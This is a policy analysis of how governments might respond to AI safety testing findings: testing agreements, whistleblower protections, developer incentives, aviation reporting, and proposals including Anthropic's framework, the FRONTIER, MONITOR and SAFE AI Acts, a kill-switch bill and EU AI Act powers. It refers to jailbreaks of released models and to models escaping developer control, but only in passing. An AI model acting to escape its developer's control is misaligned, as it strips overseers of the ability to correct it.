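Even a well-drafted agreement between Anthropic and CAISI would probably not have stopped the commerce secretary from using export controls in June 2026. His order was one form of unilateral action, a step that a tester or its government takes in response to a finding without the developer's consent. Other forms do less damage. Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak that lets a released model break into the control systems of water utilities, and the developer refuses to fix it. The government could tell the agency that protects the utilities, share the finding with an ally, warn customers, publish the finding, or order the developer to restrict the model. If the government did nothing, one of its testers might go to Congress or the press.

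### What a testing agreement can promise

An agency generally can't sign away powers that a statute gives it. American courts assume that a government contract leaves those powers intact unless it gives them up in unmistakable terms, and British public bodies can't use a contract to stop themselves from exercising them. An agreement also binds only the bodies that accept it. CAISI could promise to keep a developer's results from export-control officials, but the commerce secretary oversees both and could ask for the results.

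An agency can more easily promise to take certain steps before using a power. The Commerce Department could agree to call a named person at the company and send written reasons before issuing an order, except in emergencies. The department would keep its full power, but a company might find the promise hard to enforce in court.

| Action | What an agreement can promise | What it can't promise |
|---|---|---|
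| Publishing a finding | Time for the developer to correct errors and point out trade secrets; no working prompts | That Congress, a court or a freedom-of-information request will never bring the finding out |
| Telling another agency or an ally | Named recipients, limits on use, and notice to the developer the same day | That a recipient with its own legal powers will never use them |
| Warning users | An advance copy of the warning | That an agency with a legal duty to warn will stay quiet |
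| Restricting the model by order | Notice, written reasons and a named official to hear objections | That the government will never use export controls or another law |
| Whistleblowing by an individual tester | An internal channel and a quick answer | That staff will give up their legal right to report a danger |

If testers had to stay silent, they couldn't protect anyone from a developer that ignored their findings. The Belfer Center study described earlier found no specific public response to most significant findings, and when a developer really has ignored one, the tester needs a next step.

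The government should usually start with the mildest step that would work. For the water utilities, that might be a private warning to the operators, who could disconnect exposed systems the same day. But the mildest step for the developer isn't always the safest for the public. The government can lift an order after a week, so an order may be safer than publishing a jailbreak, which can't be undone.

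### Testers who speak out on their own

An evaluator may believe that her agency is withholding a serious finding. In the US, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That would probably cover a working jailbreak that gets a public model to help with biological weapons, but probably not a dispute over whether a model solved 4 tasks or 9.

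Since 2012, nondisclosure agreements for federal employees have had to state that they don't override these rights, so a testing agreement can't lawfully remove them. But the act doesn't protect public disclosure of information that is classified or that another statute specifically bars from disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and lawyers could argue about whether a weakness in a safeguard is one. An evaluator takes much less risk by going to an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, than by going public.

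NSA staff fall outside the act. They can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Those 21 days would use up most of a 30-day test window. A separate law protects contractors' employees if they report to Congress or an inspector general, but not if they go to the press. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 gives civil servants no public-interest defence for a damaging disclosure about defence or security.

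Even a strong legal case can take years. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to cut marshals from overnight flights, and officials dropped the plan after an outcry. The government fired him in 2006 for the disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015 because only a regulation, not a statute, had prohibited the disclosure. An evaluator with a launch date four days away needs a faster process inside the agency, such as the two-day review of dissent suggested earlier.

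### What a developer risks by sharing

A developer has to consider what the government might do with a finding. Sharing minimal access might mean handing over only the release version. Full access could include a version without safeguards, the scores from its filters and a list of known weaknesses. Ignoring goodwill and law, the developer gains by sharing fully only if

value of the extra feedback > added chance of an order × cost of an order.

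Suppose full access would give a developer extra feedback worth $20 million but raise the chance of a $500 million shutdown by 5 percentage points. The expected cost of sharing is $25 million, which is more than the feedback is worth, so the developer shares less.

Suppose those 5 points have three sources. Three points come from flaws that the developer would have fixed within days if officials had told it first. One comes from weak evidence that officials could not have defended in writing. The last comes from real dangers that the developer refuses to fix. The table shows how different limits change the result.

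| Limits on the government | Added chance of an order | Cost of an order | Expected cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $500 million | $25 million |
| Written reasons | 4% | $500 million | $20 million |
| Notice and time to repair | 2% | $500 million | $10 million |
| Both | 1% | $500 million | $5 million |
| Both, plus a time limit that halves the cost of an order | 1% | $250 million | $2.5 million |
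| A promise never to act on a finding | 0% | None | None |

If the government only has to give written reasons for acting, the developer neither gains nor loses by sharing fully. If the government must also give notice and time to repair, sharing fully is clearly worthwhile. Immunity, a promise never to act, would reduce the developer's expected losses further, but the government would learn nothing more because the developer would already be sharing everything. The government would also lose the power to act in the one case where the developer had refused to repair a real danger. In this example, procedural limits lead the developer to share as much as immunity would, with less risk to the public.

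These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the added chance is for a real company. It could even be negative, because if testers help repair a weakness, a customer or business partner can't later report it to the White House the way Amazon did in June. A developer that has just watched a competitor lose two models may also overestimate the danger. Written limits would help with this too, since the developer wouldn't have to guess what officials would do.

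A law that requires access changes the calculation by penalizing secrecy. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill that would regulate the largest AI developers, sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to give a licensed evaluator the access it needs. Suppose a developer withheld something for 30 days and thought it had a 50% chance of having to pay the full penalty. Its expected penalty would be $15 million. Sharing would avoid that and bring $20 million in feedback, for a total benefit of $35 million against the $25 million risk of an order. But a penalty works best for material the evaluator knows to ask for. A developer's engineers may still decide not to mention a weakness that nobody has asked about.

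### Limited protection in aviation

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots who hid their mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

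The US regulator, the FAA, set up a national reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and pilots can't use it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years.

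Such protection seems to have had a large effect in Denmark. In 2001 its parliament let air traffic controllers report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment if they did so within 72 hours. The country's air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Controllers had been seeing far more problems than they had been willing to report. The new law also made reporting compulsory, which must account for some of the rise, and more reports don't prove that flying became safer.

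Neither country gave up its power to act on a danger. The FAA can choose not to punish a pilot who reports a faulty instrument and still ground the aircraft. A government could likewise waive fines for a weakness that an AI developer reports promptly, while keeping the power to restrict the model. This would help less than it does in aviation, because a pilot mainly fears punishment, while a developer also fears losing customers during a shutdown. Waiving fines doesn't address that fear, so notice and time limits matter more for a developer.

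### Remedies between a warning and a shutdown

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes replacing the powers used in June with narrower ones. Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants Congress to create an independent review agency with CAISI as its technical core, and to give the government a new emergency power. He treats these as separate problems. Even with a credible tester, officials who lack suitable legal authority have to use powers designed for something else, and officials who have the authority but no credible tester may act on claims that nobody has checked.

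The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If a credible report of an acute threat arrived, it would have 72 hours to examine the claim and could then impose a temporary order. Independent experts would check the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on the problem:

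| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Release with conditions, narrower access and more logging |
| High-risk capability behind safeguards that attackers can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required repair |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

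Developers spend months examining their own models, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough for the agency because it would only have to check one claim against results it already had from the review before release. That is plausible for a specific jailbreak. CAISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, so in June it could have tried Amazon's prompts without learning the whole system first. The argument is less convincing for a new capability that the first review had missed.

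Under this timetable, Amazon's report of 11 June would have led to a decision on a temporary order by 14 June and a written determination by mid-July. A restriction could therefore have lasted longer than the 18-day shutdown, but it might have affected only cybersecurity requests. The response would still have depended largely on who classified the problem. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow, which would have meant a repair and monitoring, while officials saw a threat that might have justified an emergency order. The proposal would help most if the agency published its criteria for separating these categories before it had to apply them to a particular company.

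Rasser accepts that CAISI is too exposed to politics to do this job now. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, limit their moves between government and industry, and fund the agency from public money instead of company fees, citing proposals for about $100 million a year. He answers the charge that companies would capture such an agency by arguing that what happened in June was worse, because the result depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number".

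The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, also condemns the June order, but mainly because it restricted a commercial product without published criteria. Its analysts argue that export controls suit goods that have serial numbers and are stored in warehouses inspectors can visit. They say AI models are harder to control because a foreign customer can hide behind a virtual private network and an American can forward a model's answers abroad. They also fear a precedent that any future administration could use against a company it disliked. In R Street's view, the order amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the president had disclaimed ten days earlier. Rasser's compulsory 30-day review would address R Street's complaint about unpredictability, but it would also make review before release permanent.

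In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wants any shutdown to have a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. These conditions could apply with or without a new agency. He adds that similar cyber capabilities were already spreading to other models, so restricting one American product would gain time at most. A few weeks could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair the systems at risk, but not if the order also took away the model they were using to find the flaws. An order could avoid this by exempting approved defenders, as the government did when it let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5.

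### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic asked for government power over releases shortly before the government used such power against it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research done by AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases without having overly broad power.

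Anthropic (2026) offered several ways to combine those aims in its Advanced AI Framework that month. An agency could act on any of four violations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and outside evaluation
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place

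Possible remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the developer would have to restrict a model that people were already using. One option is to require the agency to sue, so that a judge decides the remedy. In an emergency, the agency could get a temporary restriction, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

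Another option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This would protect a developer from an official with a grudge, but it could also stop the agency from acting on the government's own test results. Suppose the outside evaluator finds nothing, and CAISI then discovers that the model will help someone culture a virus. CAISI's finding alone wouldn't count as one of the four violations, so the agency would have to show a fault in the earlier evaluation or persuade the evaluator to change its mind. Anthropic suggests that a government body could eventually serve as the evaluator, which would solve this problem.

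The framework would also leave evaluators mostly free to publish, including complaints about the developer's conduct, as long as they protected confidential information. It would require developers to give employees and contractors an anonymous way to raise concerns and would prohibit retaliation against people who report in good faith. Government testers would need a separate channel, since this one would be for people at the developer.

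In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak probably would not have met this test.

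Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. If an assessment ran from 1 to 30 April and the evaluators found the danger on 3 April, they could wait until 3 May to report it and still comply. Reporting an imminent danger shouldn't have to wait until the assessment is finished.

Critics objected more to the high threshold. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained the policies it had been advocating since June. That is true of the general approach, but the June framework had offered lawmakers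 a range of options, several of them broader than the one in the draft.

Amodei went further in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training would let a government act before a dangerous model existed, but officials would have to judge the risk with no finished model to test.

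According to the December Axios story *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that powerful companies shape for their own benefit, often to keep out smaller rivals. That concern is reasonable when a leading developer drafts the law, particularly if the companies also pay the evaluators. But Sacks had defended the June order, which relied on a far more open-ended power. Rejecting new legislation would leave that power in place with fewer limits than the bills in Congress would impose.

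### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike a draft from Senate negotiators reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

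The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public procedure for an emergency. The July version, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to allow it, but would have to explain why in writing.

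If the secretary had used this power on 12 June 2026, the dates would have been as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Provisional order takes effect |
| 15 June | Last day to send the order and its basis to Congress |
| 22 June | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 22 July | Last day for a decision, if the developer made its request on 22 June |
| 27 July | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

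A final order issued on 22 July would last until 20 October. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

This would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked. The order would have had to describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them, and any repair that could remove the danger. At the hearing, the secretary would have had to share all the information he had relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. He could also have limited the order to certain users or uses.

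The main weakness is that the secretary who issued the order, or an official he chose, would also decide the hearing. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company could therefore lose a model for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June shutdown, without reaching a judge. It could get a faster answer by asking the secretary to lift the order, because he would have to respond within 14 days. Congress could shorten the wait for a judge by amending the bill to let courts quickly hear requests to suspend provisional orders.

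The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could not use export controls for that purpose, though perhaps they still could if they gave a different reason, such as preventing a foreign army from using the model. Without such a clause, officials in a hurry could avoid a careful procedure by choosing whichever law required the least explanation.

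Independent evaluators licensed under the bill would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. The bill doesn't expressly require them to tell the developer at the same time. If an earlier assessment no longer held, they would have seven days to send a supplemental report to both the secretary and the developer. The secretary could therefore learn of a flaw several days before the engineers who could repair it. Evaluators could notify both at the same time without extra work.

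Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act uses a different default. Developers would need a licence before releasing an advanced model, so the government could keep a model off the market by withholding one. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach, but would rely on independent organisations for the testing. Licensing models before release means that customers don't lose a product they already use. It also gives a slow or understaffed regulator much more power, because the regulator can stop a release by failing to finish its work.

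OpenAI proposed nearly the opposite in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let CAISI block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. With CAISI's 2026 budget, many models could have been released without a completed evaluation.

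The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before outside release. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and a targeted emergency power for serious and immediate dangers. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, partly because CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities.

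Its timetable is a problem, however. The secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, the secretary could halt a model before the evaluators and safety standards that should inform the decision were in place. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring CAISI to reproduce a finding before an order could last more than a few days.

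Partial restrictions also need technical preparation. In June, Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't tell which customers were foreign nationals. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The ability to slow a model or switch off one feature could be more useful than the shutdown power, because officials could then ask for something less drastic.

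### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act already lets officials investigate and restrict a model, though it doesn't require approval before release. Articles 91 to 93 give the European Commission three powers over general-purpose models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Under article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's servers or by other means, including source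 code. Each demand must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission uses these powers, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers a fix during these talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A developer that refuses a demand under any of the three articles risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

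| Scheme | Trigger for restricting a model | Time limits | Proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser's proposal | Credible and acute threat | 72-hour review; written decision within 30 days | Government must support its finding, and independent experts check it | Courts |
| Anthropic's June framework | One of four listed violations | Temporary remedies end after a set period unless a court upholds them | Depends on the option; under one, the agency must persuade a court | Expedited court review |
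| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | Secretary must show adequate evidence at a hearing | Hearing first, then court after a final order |
| EU AI Act | Commission considers a restriction necessary and appropriate | Commission sets deadlines; no fixed expiry for a restriction | Commission must give reasons | EU courts |

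The European trigger is broader than the FRONTIER Act's, and a restriction doesn't end automatically. But the Commission has a series of milder steps it can take first, and a developer can usually see which legal power the Commission is using. The Commission can also turn an offer of repair into a binding commitment, which would have been valuable in Washington in June, when the two sides couldn't agree on whether Anthropic had refused to make one.

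The Commission's power to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, there was no public record of it restricting a model under article 93. It may have acted privately, since requests for information can remain confidential. But without a public case, nobody yet knows how long a European evaluation takes, or whether the Commission would order a leading model off the market over a developer's objection.
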